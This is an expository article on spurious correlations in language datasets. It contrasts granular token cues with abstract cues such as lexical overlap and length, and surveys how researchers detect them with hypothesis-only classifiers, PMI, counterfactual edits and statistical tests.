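# Granular and abstract spurious features in language data: two kinds of shortcut cue and how each is detected

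## Spurious correlations and the tasks they were found in

A spurious correlation in language data is a link between a property of a text and its label that holds in the collected examples but not in the task they represent. Language models trained on labelled examples often come to depend on such links, and they fail on texts where the links don't hold. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, documented a simple case with BERT, a language model from Google, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. BERT correctly accepts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also accepts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same sentence, which is wrong. In both pairs, every word of the second sentence appears in the first. BERT scored 100% on a thousand passive sentences of the first type and 0% on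 a thousand of the second. A model that accepted any second sentence whose words all appear in the first would get the same results. BERT still scored 84.1% on the standard test set for the task.

A feature is any property that a program can compute from an input, such as "contains the word *not*" or "all words recur". Researchers call a feature a spurious feature, or an artifact, when its link to the label is spurious. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that relies on such a feature. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) divides artifacts into granular ones, such as the presence of a single word, and abstract ones, such as the overlap between two sentences.

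### Text classifiers and how people test them

Deciding whether one sentence implies another is a text classification task, in which a model assigns a text or a pair of texts one label from a fixed list. The model processes the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. BERT is first pretrained on a very large amount of unlabelled text, where it learns, among other things, to fill in missing words. To turn it into a classifier, researchers add a small layer on top that converts BERT's internal representation of a text into a probability for each label, then adjust the model's weights on labelled examples. This second stage, called fine-tuning, minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(y|x) over the training examples, where p̂(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y for the text x.

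The loss falls whenever the model gives the correct label a higher probability, whatever features it uses to do so. If a crude rule already gets most training examples right, a better rule can reduce the loss only a little further, so training does little to push the model toward it.

The usual test does not catch a model that relies on a spurious correlation. Dataset makers tend to split one collection of examples at random into a training part and a test part, so a rule that works by accident in one also works in the other. Robert Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A network must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or the object's position, which happens to correlate with the category in these pictures. All three rules pass a test on pictures from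 the same source. The network in the paper learned position. Telling the rules apart requires test data from a different distribution, such as pictures in which size or position varies at random.

*PAWS*, a dataset by Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, whether or not they mean the same, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". According to *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), a BERT model trained to recognise paraphrased questions scored about 91.3% on questions from its training source and 32.2% on 677 question pairs from *PAWS*. Random guessing would give 50%, so a score this low suggests that the model was applying a rule that fails systematically on these pairs.

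### The tasks and datasets

Much of the research concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task in the opening example. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and usually labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", because the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The same premise contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might or might not be true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, included these sentences in their instructions to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online.

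Six datasets recur in this literature.

- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus that Bowman and colleagues built, has 570,152 premise–hypothesis pairs. Nearly all the premises are photo captions, and about 2,500 workers contributed the rest.
- MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, follows the same recipe with 433,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took its premises from ten genres, among them fiction, telephone conversations and government documents.
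- The IMDB reviews, from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, are 50,000 strongly positive or strongly negative film reviews, half for training and half for testing.
- BoolQ pairs 16,000 yes/no questions from Google searches, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?", with Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, report that about 62% of the answers are "yes".
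- QQP, or Quora Question Pairs, has over 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, with a label for whether the two are duplicates. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, "What is software consulting?" and "What is Software consultant designation?" are not.
- DWMW17 takes its name from its makers' initials and the year. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had crowd workers sort tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither, which gave 24,802 tweets with a majority label.

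### How cues get into the data

For each caption, SNLI workers were paid to write one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). People who do this many times settle into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often wrote entailments by making the premise vaguer, neutral sentences by adding a purpose, and contradictions by negating something. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the entailment mentions "at least three people", the neutral sentence says she sells them to support her family, and the contradiction says she is *not* taking money. Other habits depend on the photographs. The word "cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the pictures show dogs.

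These habits leave enough information in the hypothesis for a classifier to often predict the label without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis, and it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Newer models can use these cues too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, reaches 61.6% accuracy given only the hypothesis and 89.4% given both sentences.

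Changing the genre of the text barely reduces the hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy on MNLI. Only five of the dataset's ten genres occur in the training data, and Williams and colleagues provide a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the other five. The classifier scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set. Workers followed much the same prompt for every genre, so their habits carried over. A test set from a different distribution exposes a shortcut only if the correlation between the cue and the label changes.

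Some of the workers' habits seem to come from the instructions. In the SNLI example about two dogs, the entailed sentence contains "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral one adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"). "Animal" and "outdoors" are also among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in the finished dataset, and Gururangan and colleagues infer from this resemblance that the example probably primed the workers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined this more systematically in 14 benchmarks, mostly for question answering. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one dominant pattern of words, and 60.5% of the collected data had it too. In Quoref, a reading test, about 36% of the instruction examples begin "What is the name", and so do about 59% of the questions the workers wrote.

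Parmar and colleagues compared data that workers wrote with and without examples in front of them, for two of the benchmarks, and found that the dominant pattern was substantially rarer without examples. This suggests that the pattern came partly from the examples, not just from the natural way to ask. Its effect on models was moderate. After training on the full data, the smaller models averaged an F1 score (a measure of answer quality) of 56.4 on test examples with the pattern and 52.4 on those without it. The larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4.

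The choice of texts can also introduce cues. Quora's first sample for QQP had many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added negative examples, some of them pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tried to predict the labels without the text of the questions, using only three counts: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. Their classifier reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.6% for a neural network that processed the text. They hypothesize that the added questions occur only a few times each, which marks their pairs as negative.

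Davidson and colleagues built DWMW17 by searching Twitter for terms from a lexicon of hate words. The lexicon was imprecise. It included "bird" and "charlie", and a majority of coders judged only 5% of the tweets to be hate speech. The search also excluded any hateful tweet that contained none of the listed terms. Most of the hateful tweets that their classifier labeled harmless had no slurs or curse words.

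BoolQ avoids some of this because the people who typed its questions into Google did not know the answers and were not writing for a dataset. Models that see only the question do very poorly. But text from natural sources can still contain shortcuts. Some IMDB reviewers, who were also writing for their own purposes, put their score out of ten in the review.

### What counts as an artifact

Pezeshkpour and colleagues give a definition that does not depend on how the cue got in. Let f be a function of the input x, with f(x) = 1 if x has a certain feature and f(x) = 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution that the training examples come from, with all the accidents of their collection, and let D* be an ideal distribution that represents the task one actually wants the model to learn. Then f is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label y in D but not in D*. In terms of probabilities,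 for at least one label y,

P_D(y | f(x) = 1) ≠ P_D(y | f(x) = 0),

while for every label y,

P_D*(y | f(x) = 1) = P_D*(y | f(x) = 0).

Let f(x) = 1 when the hypothesis contains "not". In SNLI, these hypotheses are more likely to be labeled contradiction, because workers often used negation when they had to write a false sentence. If hypotheses with "not" are equally likely to be true, false or undecided in D*, the word is an artifact.

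An artifact is therefore a flaw in the distribution of examples, and every individual example may be correct. The sentence about the woman who is not taking money, for instance, does contradict its premise. This is also why deleting examples is a poor remedy. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, creating a new artifact in which "no" predicts that a hypothesis is not a contradiction.

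The difficulty is that D* is hypothetical, so nobody can draw examples from it. As a stand-in, Pezeshkpour and colleagues imagine well-trained annotators with the relevant expertise who label a careful sample of the texts the model will process in use. That would usually cost too much, and someone would still have to decide which texts those are and what the labels should mean. This decision affects what counts as an artifact. For example, a film rating of "8/10" goes with a positive opinion in any realistic collection of reviews, so it is an artifact only if the task is to infer the opinion from the prose, which the researchers say they assume.

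Taken literally, the definition is also strict. Even in an ideal sample, sentences that share all their words may well entail each other somewhat more often than other sentences do, and word overlap would then not count as an artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues still treat it as one, so in practice the term also covers features whose link to the label is much stronger in the data than the task warrants.

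Other researchers define spuriousness differently, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists several definitions in use. In the broadest, Matt Gardner and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that every simple correlation between a single feature and the label in a language task is spurious. Such correlations can be found by counting, but calling them all spurious is still a judgement about what language tasks demand, and not everyone shares it. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the review "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint, so most people would call only the first correlation spurious. The counts alone do not show this difference. Eisenstein concludes that any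 meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task, which seems right when deciding what to remove from a dataset.

### Data, model and prediction

Even when researchers agree that a feature is spurious, they still have to establish separately whether it is in the data, whether the model uses it, and whether it determined a particular prediction.

Hypothesis-only scores measure how well a model can predict the label without seeing the premise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* argues that any accuracy up to 61.6% on SNLI probably rests on spurious correlations. But a model given both sentences might get the same examples right by comparing them, so the hypothesis-only score doesn't show whether that model relies on spurious correlations.

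Testing whether a model uses a cue requires intervening on the cue or building inputs around it. *UNMASK* (2026) intervenes on cues in MNLI. In the data, the odds of entailment are about 3.2 times as high when premise and hypothesis overlap in more than half their words. Intervening on this cue lowered the predicted probability by about 13 percentage points on average, and both model architectures in the study relied on it. Three cues for contradiction were just as present in the data but affected only BERT. For QQP, Zhang and colleagues built inputs by pairing each of 517,970 questions with itself. Although every pair was therefore a perfect duplicate, a neural network trained on QQP tended to give lower scores to questions that occurred only once in the data. The network had no access to the counts, so it must have picked up the pattern through the wording.

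Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a BERT model, fine-tuned on 5,000 IMDB film reviews, on 100 other reviews that had a rating in the text. Deleting the rating changed 9 of the 100 predictions, and replacing it with its opposite (for example, changing a 1 to a 9) changed 34. The model plainly uses ratings, but 91 predictions stayed the same without them, presumably because the rest of the text supported the same label.

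## What makes a spurious feature granular or abstract

Pezeshkpour and colleagues define granular features as discrete units of the input, such as individual tokens, and abstract features as higher-level patterns, such as lexical overlap, the share of one text's words that also occur in the text it is paired with. In their case studies, they treat the ratings in IMDB reviews as granular, along with tokens such as "!", "you" and "white", which affected whether a BERT model trained on DWMW17 judged a tweet toxic. They treat the form of some BoolQ questions, such as "Is X the same as Y?", as abstract.

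The search method depends on the kind of artifact. For granular artifacts, a program counts how often each token appears among the most important ones. For abstract artifacts, a person reads examples with the important words highlighted and looks for what the examples have in common.

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, adopted the division and limited their automatic search to granular features. Their example is "Spielberg", a name that a model may take as a sign of praise if most of the training reviews that mention him are positive. They define a cue as a sequence of tokens, so a "discrete unit" can be one token or several, and "not" together with "bad" also counts as granular. One cue they found in a model trained on MNLI was "is" together with "always" in the hypothesis, which tended to make the model predict neutral.

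### A more precise definition

Neither team specifies how large a unit can be or what makes a pattern higher-level. One way to distinguish the two kinds of feature is by what a program must contain to compute them. A program for a granular feature must contain the unit itself, and it returns 1 if that unit occurs in the text or in a given part of it, such as the hypothesis. A program for an abstract feature computes a relation or a total over many units, and its result can be the same even if the words are different.

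In *UNMASK*, a language model writes each candidate cue as a line of Python, which makes the difference easy to see. The negation cue lists 21 words, from "never" to "mustn't", and is true if any of them occurs in the hypothesis. The overlap cue counts the distinct words that the two sentences share, divides by the number of words in the shorter sentence and checks whether the result is above 0.5. It contains no English words. If someone replaced every word in MNLI with a made-up one, always using the same replacement for the same word, the overlap cue would pick out the same pairs as before, but the negation cue would pick out none.

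### An overlap cue that single-token checks miss

An abstract cue can predict the label well even when no single token does. For example, in an invented set of 200 premise–hypothesis pairs, each sentence contains either "cat" or "dog", and each of the four combinations appears in 50 pairs.

| Word in premise | Word in hypothesis | Entailment | Not entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 45 | 5 |
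| dog | dog | 45 | 5 |
| cat | dog | 5 | 45 |
| dog | cat | 5 | 45 |

Half of the 200 pairs are entailments. The word "cat" occurs in 100 premises. In 50 of these pairs the hypothesis also has "cat", and 45 of them are entailments. In the other 50 the hypothesis has "dog", and 5 are entailments. So

P(entailment | "cat" in premise) = (45 + 5) / 100 = 0.5.

The sum is the same for "dog" in the premise, "cat" in the hypothesis and "dog" in the hypothesis. None of the four tokens gives any information about the label. But

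P(entailment | same word in both) = (45 + 45) / 100 = 0.9,

and for pairs with different words the figure is 0.1. A model that only checked whether the words match would label 180 of the 200 pairs correctly.

The result depends a little on how one counts. In *Competency Problems*, whose idea of an artifact is close to the granular kind, Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word, regardless of which sentence it is in. "Cat" appears 200 times in the invented data, and 100 of those appearances are in entailment pairs, so this check also gives 50%. A cruder check, for whether "cat" occurs anywhere in the pair, would find 55 entailments among 150 pairs, or 37%. "Dog" also gets 37%, because every pair with different words contains both animals and so lowers both percentages. A reader would be misled into thinking that both words are signs of non-entailment, and would still not know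 about the overlap.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* gives a similar example with four two-word reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, but each phrase determines the label. A model could get all four right by learning what "not" does to a word or by memorising the phrases. If it memorised them, it would probably misjudge "not very good". So data that pass a single-word check may still contain a spurious rule, a legitimate rule or both. Also balancing the word pairs would not solve the problem. The paper illustrates this with XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Once every combination of inputs occurs equally often with each label, the inputs no longer help predict the label and a model has nothing to learn. The cat and dog data are a noisy version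 of the same function with the labels reversed.

Checking pairs of tokens would reveal the pattern in the invented data, since "cat" in both sentences gives 90% entailment. This is unwieldy in real data. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, which makes 784 million possible pairs of a premise word and a hypothesis word, most of which occur rarely or never. The check would also return only a list of pairs ("cat" with "cat", "dog" with "dog"), and someone would still have to work out the relation behind it. If both sentences are about a horse and "horse" is not on the list, a model that memorised the list has no basis for a prediction, while a model that compares words will predict entailment.

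### Cues made of several tokens

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, divide cues made of particular words more finely. To evaluate methods that highlight important words, they planted artificial tokens in three text classification datasets, in one of three ways:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also in the text.
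- Ordered pair: "#0" and "#1" both occur, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They call all of these lexical shortcuts and contrast them with "more abstract" ones, such as overlap and syntactic cues. They make this distinction because highlighting can show a cue made up of particular words, but even a simple rule about grammar and position would be hard to recognise from a dozen highlighted words.

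Single-token checks can miss a cue that isn't abstract, which complicates the lesson of the cat and dog example. Every text with the ordered-pair cue contains both tokens, so the presence of either one gives no information about the label. A single-token check therefore misses the cue, just as it misses overlap. But the cue isn't abstract, because it consists of two particular tokens and would disappear if someone replaced them.

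*UNMASK* found a similarly mixed natural cue in MNLI. The cue is present when exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", and it multiplies the odds of contradiction by about 5.6. Its program contains a list of words, like the program for a granular feature, but it also has to compare the two sentences.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues call ratings in film reviews granular. They checked whether a method had found the ratings by looking for a number from 1 to 10 among the tokens it ranked highest. But Bastings and colleagues point out that "3" alone does not indicate a negative review, and that "3", "out", "of" and "10" predict nothing when they are far apart or in a different order. The short phrase "3 out of 10" predicts the label, and it is still granular under Haraguchi and colleagues' broader definition, which allows sequences.

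Ratings also take many forms, which is a harder problem. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, found "my grade: D", "my vote is eight" and half a star "from ****" in IMDB, as well as the usual scores out of ten. Each of these forms appeared with one label in at least 93% of the reviews that contained it. A list of tokens can cover only the forms that someone has already seen, and reviewers can use new ones.

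### Word classes, length and templates

For any class of words, a model may have learned the class itself or only a list of its members. The difference matters little in practice for negation, because English has few negation words and a list of 21 covers most of what people write. For larger classes, testing the model on members it did not see in training can show which it has learned.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used place names as a cue in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They added a sentence to Yelp reviews, "I wrote this review in", followed by a country or a city. Five-star reviews always got a country, one-star reviews always got a city, and the proportions shifted gradually in between. The training data used 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test data used 46 other countries and 40 other cities. BERT predicted the star rating correctly for 65.0% of the test reviews when the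 pattern held and for 38.1% when the researchers reversed it. Memorising the training names would not have helped with the new ones, so BERT must have learned something about countries and cities in general. It had presumably already learned which names belong together during pretraining. The cue depends on what kind of thing the words refer to, so it is neither a set of tokens nor a pattern that holds whatever the words are.

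Length is clearly an abstract feature, because it is a total and doesn't depend on any particular word. One of the cues in *UNMASK* is a hypothesis more than one and a half times as long as the premise, which multiplies the odds of neutral by about 3.3. An abstract cue like this can still affect the counts of single words, because a longer sentence has room for more common words. In SNLI, the two words that *Competency Problems* links most strongly to neutral are "for" and "to", partly because workers tended to add a purpose. Friedman and colleagues found more broadly that neutral hypotheses tend to contain material with no counterpart in the premise, including adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" and small words such as "a" and "his". A single-word check would detect some of this pattern, but only as separate facts about individual words.

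In the BoolQ questions, a pattern can be hard to tell from a token. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that when their model got a question wrong, the training examples with the most influence on its answer tended to have the same form as the question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential example was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" They call this artifact abstract, but questions of this form all contain the word "same". For half of the test questions with that word, "same" was among the ten tokens that best distinguished the most influential training examples from the least influential.

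They then reworded the questions. "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the word "same" and changes the form, but does not change the correct answer. The model changed 10% of its answers. "Is X different from Y?" removes the word and reverses the correct answer, so every answer should have changed, but only 23% did. The other 77% did not change even though the word "same" and the original form were both gone, so neither can be the whole explanation. The researchers also note that this form of question is not associated with a particular answer in the dataset. It therefore does not strictly meet their own definition of an artifact.

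A template need not contain fixed words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied templates that are only sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a participle. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same sequence, and a language model still answered "France".

Their controlled experiment gave mixed evidence on whether this cue holds whatever the words are. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on statements in which each domain of facts had its own template. The models completed 92–94% of the facts correctly with the wording from training, but only 40–51% with a template from another domain, so the template mattered. Replacing key words with their antonyms made almost no difference (90–93%), while replacing them with random words of the same part of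 speech reduced the score to 13–24%. The models could therefore still complete the facts when words had the wrong meaning, as long as the sentence was reasonably fluent, but the part-of-speech sequence alone was not enough.

### Other ways to classify cues by form

More recent classifications have more than two classes. Zhou and colleagues distinguish occurrence, style and concept. Occurrence covers a single term, a set of synonyms or a category such as countries. Style covers formality and a particular author's manner. Concept covers the subjects a text discusses. For example, a model meant to rate how a beer feels in the mouth might instead rely on whether the review mentions the aroma or whether the reviewer liked the aroma.

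*MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing several shortcuts at once, lists lexical, overlap, position and style shortcuts in text. *UNMASK* groups patterns into lexical, structural and relational classes. Structural patterns are measurable properties of a text's organisation, such as length or punctuation density. Relational patterns require comparing the content of two inputs, so they exist only in tasks with paired texts. *UNMASK* used these classes mainly to make the language model propose more varied cues, and no later stage of the method uses them.

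Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They tried to keep each document's meaning intact while changing five features: style, source (for instance, by having a language model paraphrase the text), logic (the order of the sentences), format (such as HTML or JSON) and metadata (a date or a web address). They use "spurious" more loosely than Pezeshkpour and colleagues do. They count a feature as spurious if it is irrelevant to the meaning but can change the model's answer, whether or not it correlated with a label in the training data.

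These classes include at least two kinds of abstract feature. Some depend on the kind of words or the subject, and others on counts, comparisons or arrangement.

| Classification | Particular tokens | Kinds of words, manner or subject | Counts, comparisons, order and layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | single token, token in context, ordered pair | none | overlap and syntactic cues (mentioned but not tested) |
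| Zhou and colleagues | single term, synonyms | category, style, concept | none |
| *MiMu* | lexical | style | overlap, position |
| Yang and colleagues | metadata | style, source | logic, format |
| *UNMASK* | lexical | none | structural, relational |

The placement in the table is approximate. Formal style involves sentence structure as well as vocabulary, and JSON can often be recognised from its curly brackets. Zhou and colleagues have no class for overlap or length, perhaps because they worked with single texts and inserted the cues themselves. *UNMASK* has no class for style or subject because it requires a line of code that is either true or false of a text, and it acknowledges that topic and style cannot take that form. Sentence order is the clearest example of a feature that word counts cannot detect, since reversing the sentences of a document leaves the count of every word unchanged.

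### Two classes or a scale

The main argument for separating granular from abstract features is practical. A dataset's vocabulary is a complete list of its single-token cues, so a program can check them all without anyone first guessing which ones matter. Relations and totals have no such list, so a person or model must first propose one to check, such as a comparison of two sentences.

However, this difference disappears once a cue has a definition. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues represent an input as a row of zeros and ones, one for each feature, and they admit that what counts as a "simple feature" is somewhat arbitrary. They mostly use words, but for a task in which a parser has to decide whether "with forks" belongs to "ate" or to "spaghetti", they use pairs of a verb and a preposition. A researcher could also add a column for "the two sentences contain the same animal".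 In the cat and dog data, this column would show 90% entailment, and the check that flagged no individual token would flag it.

Friedman and colleagues apply this idea to grammar. They use a program to divide each text into a tree of phrases, and treat every complete branch as a feature that is either present or absent. A branch can be a single word or a longer phrase. A pair of sentences shares one tree, so a branch can also represent a change from one sentence to the other. SNLI contains a real case similar to the cat and dog example. In 1,235 of the training pairs they used, the hypothesis replaces the subject with an opposite or a rival, such as "man" with "woman" or "dog" with "cat", and 91.1% of these pairs are contradictions.

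Their method sometimes splits an abstract pattern into several features. In QQP, overlap appears as many separate matches, such as "how" in one question with "how" in the other, and a reader has to recognise what the matches have in common.

The same researchers also simplified some of their SNLI features in steps. One of the original features requires that "man" in the premise correspond to "human" in the hypothesis, as in "A man is walking" and "A human is walking". A simpler version requires only that the premise contain "man" and the hypothesis contain "human", so it also admits "A man is feeding ducks" with "A man is feeding a human". The simplest version requires only that the hypothesis contain "human". As the features became simpler, they occurred in more examples but predicted the label less well. This gradual change fits a scale better than two separate classes, but the two classes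 are still useful for deciding whether a search can start from a list of tokens.

Neither view predicts how strongly a model will rely on a cue. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Yelp reviews, reversing the correlation lowered BERT's accuracy by 27 percentage points when the cue was the single word "honestly". The drop was just as large when the cue was whether the review imitated Shakespeare or Hemingway, but only 19 points when it was any of 15 phrases that mean roughly "honestly". An author's style comes with its own vocabulary, which weakens the comparison. One of their sample texts in the style of Shakespeare contains "dost" and "thine", and BERT could have recognised the style from such words, in which case it learned a granular shortcut from an abstract feature of the data.

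## Single-token cues and the counting tests that find them

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier that labelled 67% of SNLI's test examples correctly without the premise. They built it with fastText, which reduces a text to its words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it could learn only cues one or two words long. Two other classifiers without access to the premise had similar scores, so the result does not depend much on fastText.

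### The words behind the score

The words most closely tied to each label suggest how the workers wrote their sentences.

| Label | Words tied to it | What the workers probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "some", "at least", "various", "person" | replaced a specific word or an exact number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | "tall", "sad", "popular", "first", "favorite", "because" | added a detail or a reason that the premise does not mention |
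| Contradiction | "nobody", "no", "never", "nothing", "sleeping", "naked", "cat" | negated the premise, or wrote something incompatible with it |

Some of these words contradict almost any caption. "Sleeping" contradicts any caption about people doing something, and "naked" contradicts any caption that describes clothes. But even the most predictive words are not very frequent, so the classifier's 67% must come from many small habits of wording.

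The length of a hypothesis, like its words, can be a cue to its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. A classifier that can measure length could use this pattern, so a high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypothesis contains some cue, but not that the cue is granular.

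Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to divide each test set into easy examples, which it labelled correctly, and hard examples, which it got wrong. They then tested three neural networks that received both sentences. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI's matched set it scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because examples with a telltale word may also be easier for a model that compares the sentences. DIIN must have used the premise to some extent to get nearly three quarters of SNLI's hard examples right.

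### Changing a rating or blanking out a word

Changing the cue and checking whether the prediction changes gives more direct evidence. In the IMDB experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, removing the rating from a review changed 9% of BERT's predictions, and replacing it with ten minus the rating changed 34%. Setting the rating to 1 in every positive review and 10 in every negative one changed only slightly more, 38%, although it alters many ratings more drastically. For example, a 6 in a positive review becomes a 1 instead of a 4.

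The same researchers fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 tweets from DWMW17. They used attribution methods, which score tokens by their contribution to a prediction, to list suspicious tokens. They excluded words in a hate speech lexicon because those are real signs of toxicity. Then they replaced each remaining token with a blank wherever it occurred and counted how often the prediction changed. Blanking out "white" changed the prediction in 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 13.6% for "you", 12.7% for "the", 12.5% for "is" and 7.6% for the exclamation mark. The average for a randomly chosen token was 1.8%.

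The result for "white" is the largest, but it is harder to interpret than some others. "Trash" was also on the list, and "white trash" is an insult, so blanking out either word may change what a tweet means. "The" and "is" are better evidence of a shortcut, because neither word makes a tweet more hateful. Blanking out any word makes a sentence less natural, but the low figure for random tokens suggests that this alone rarely matters.

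### Pointwise mutual information

Both experiments require a suspect. A counting test produces suspects by going through the whole vocabulary. To find the words in the table above, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would do so if they were independent. Dividing both by p(word) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

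PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ].

The value is 0 if the label is as common with the word as it is overall, and positive if it is more common. With three equally common labels and natural logarithms, the highest possible value is log 3, or about 1.10, for a word that occurs with only one label.

PMI does not account for how much data there is. Suppose a common token occurs 900 times, 400 of them with one label, and a rare token occurs 9 times, 6 of them with one label. The common token has a PMI of log(0.444/0.333), about 0.29. The rare token ranks higher, with a PMI of log(0.667/0.333), about 0.69. But a token with no link to the labels would reach 6 out of 9 for a given label about 4% of the time, and a large vocabulary has thousands of rare words. In the extreme case, every word that occurs once gets the maximum PMI for the label it happens to occur with.

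Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing the counts, adding a constant of 100 to each. If the constant is added to the count for each label, the common token now has 500 out of 1,200 and a PMI of 0.22. The rare token has 106 out of 309, and its PMI falls to 0.03. The common token now sensibly ranks higher, but the data don't determine that the constant should be 100.

### The claim that every such correlation is spurious

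*Competency Problems* replaces the constant with a statistical test, based on its claim that every simple correlation between a feature and the label is spurious. With two labels, p(y | x_i) should then be 0.5 for every feature i, where x_i = 1 means that the feature is present. The paper calls a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

Gardner and colleagues argue that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its parts combine, and that each part alone is largely uninformative about the whole. For example, a fluent speaker knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They concede that "amazing" is correlated with praise in a random sample of real reviews, and that a system meant only to sort such reviews should use it. In their view, the correlation reflects how often people use the word in film reviews,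 and a dataset for building or testing a machine that understands language has to remove it.

Other researchers dispute that a word like "amazing" is spurious. The test is useful either way, because it measures how far a word departs from an even balance between labels.

### How a small bias becomes a permanent one

Gardner and colleagues model how human habits upset the balance by imagining a person who draws examples from a source in which every feature is balanced. If an example has a certain feature and the label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. For example, if the feature is the word "amazing" and 0 means a negative review, a high r represents someone who rarely thinks of using the word in a negative review.

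Take 200 drawn examples that contain the feature. About 100 have the label 1, and the person keeps them all. About 100 have the label 0, and the person keeps 100 × (1 − r). The proportion of kept examples with the label 1 is therefore

p = 100 / (100 + 100 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

Without bias, r = 0 and p = 0.5. If the person rejects half of the examples with label 0, p rises to 0.67, and if they reject all of them, p is 1. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of the result, not as a description of how people write datasets.

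In a dataset with n examples of the feature, the observed proportion varies around p with the usual binomial variance,

p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² × n).

(*Competency Problems* prints this with the fraction squared once more, apparently by mistake. The argument needs only a variance that shrinks as n grows.)

This is why collecting more data in the same way does not help. Suppose that r is only 0.1, so that p is 0.526. Among 100 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.05, which is too large to distinguish the proportion from 0.5. Among 10,000 examples it is about 0.005, and the proportion is more than five standard deviations from 0.5. The bias is the same size but easier to detect, and a model has more examples to learn it from. Gardner and colleagues observed this effect in SNLI, where a random 24% of the data had many fewer words with a detectable bias than the full set.

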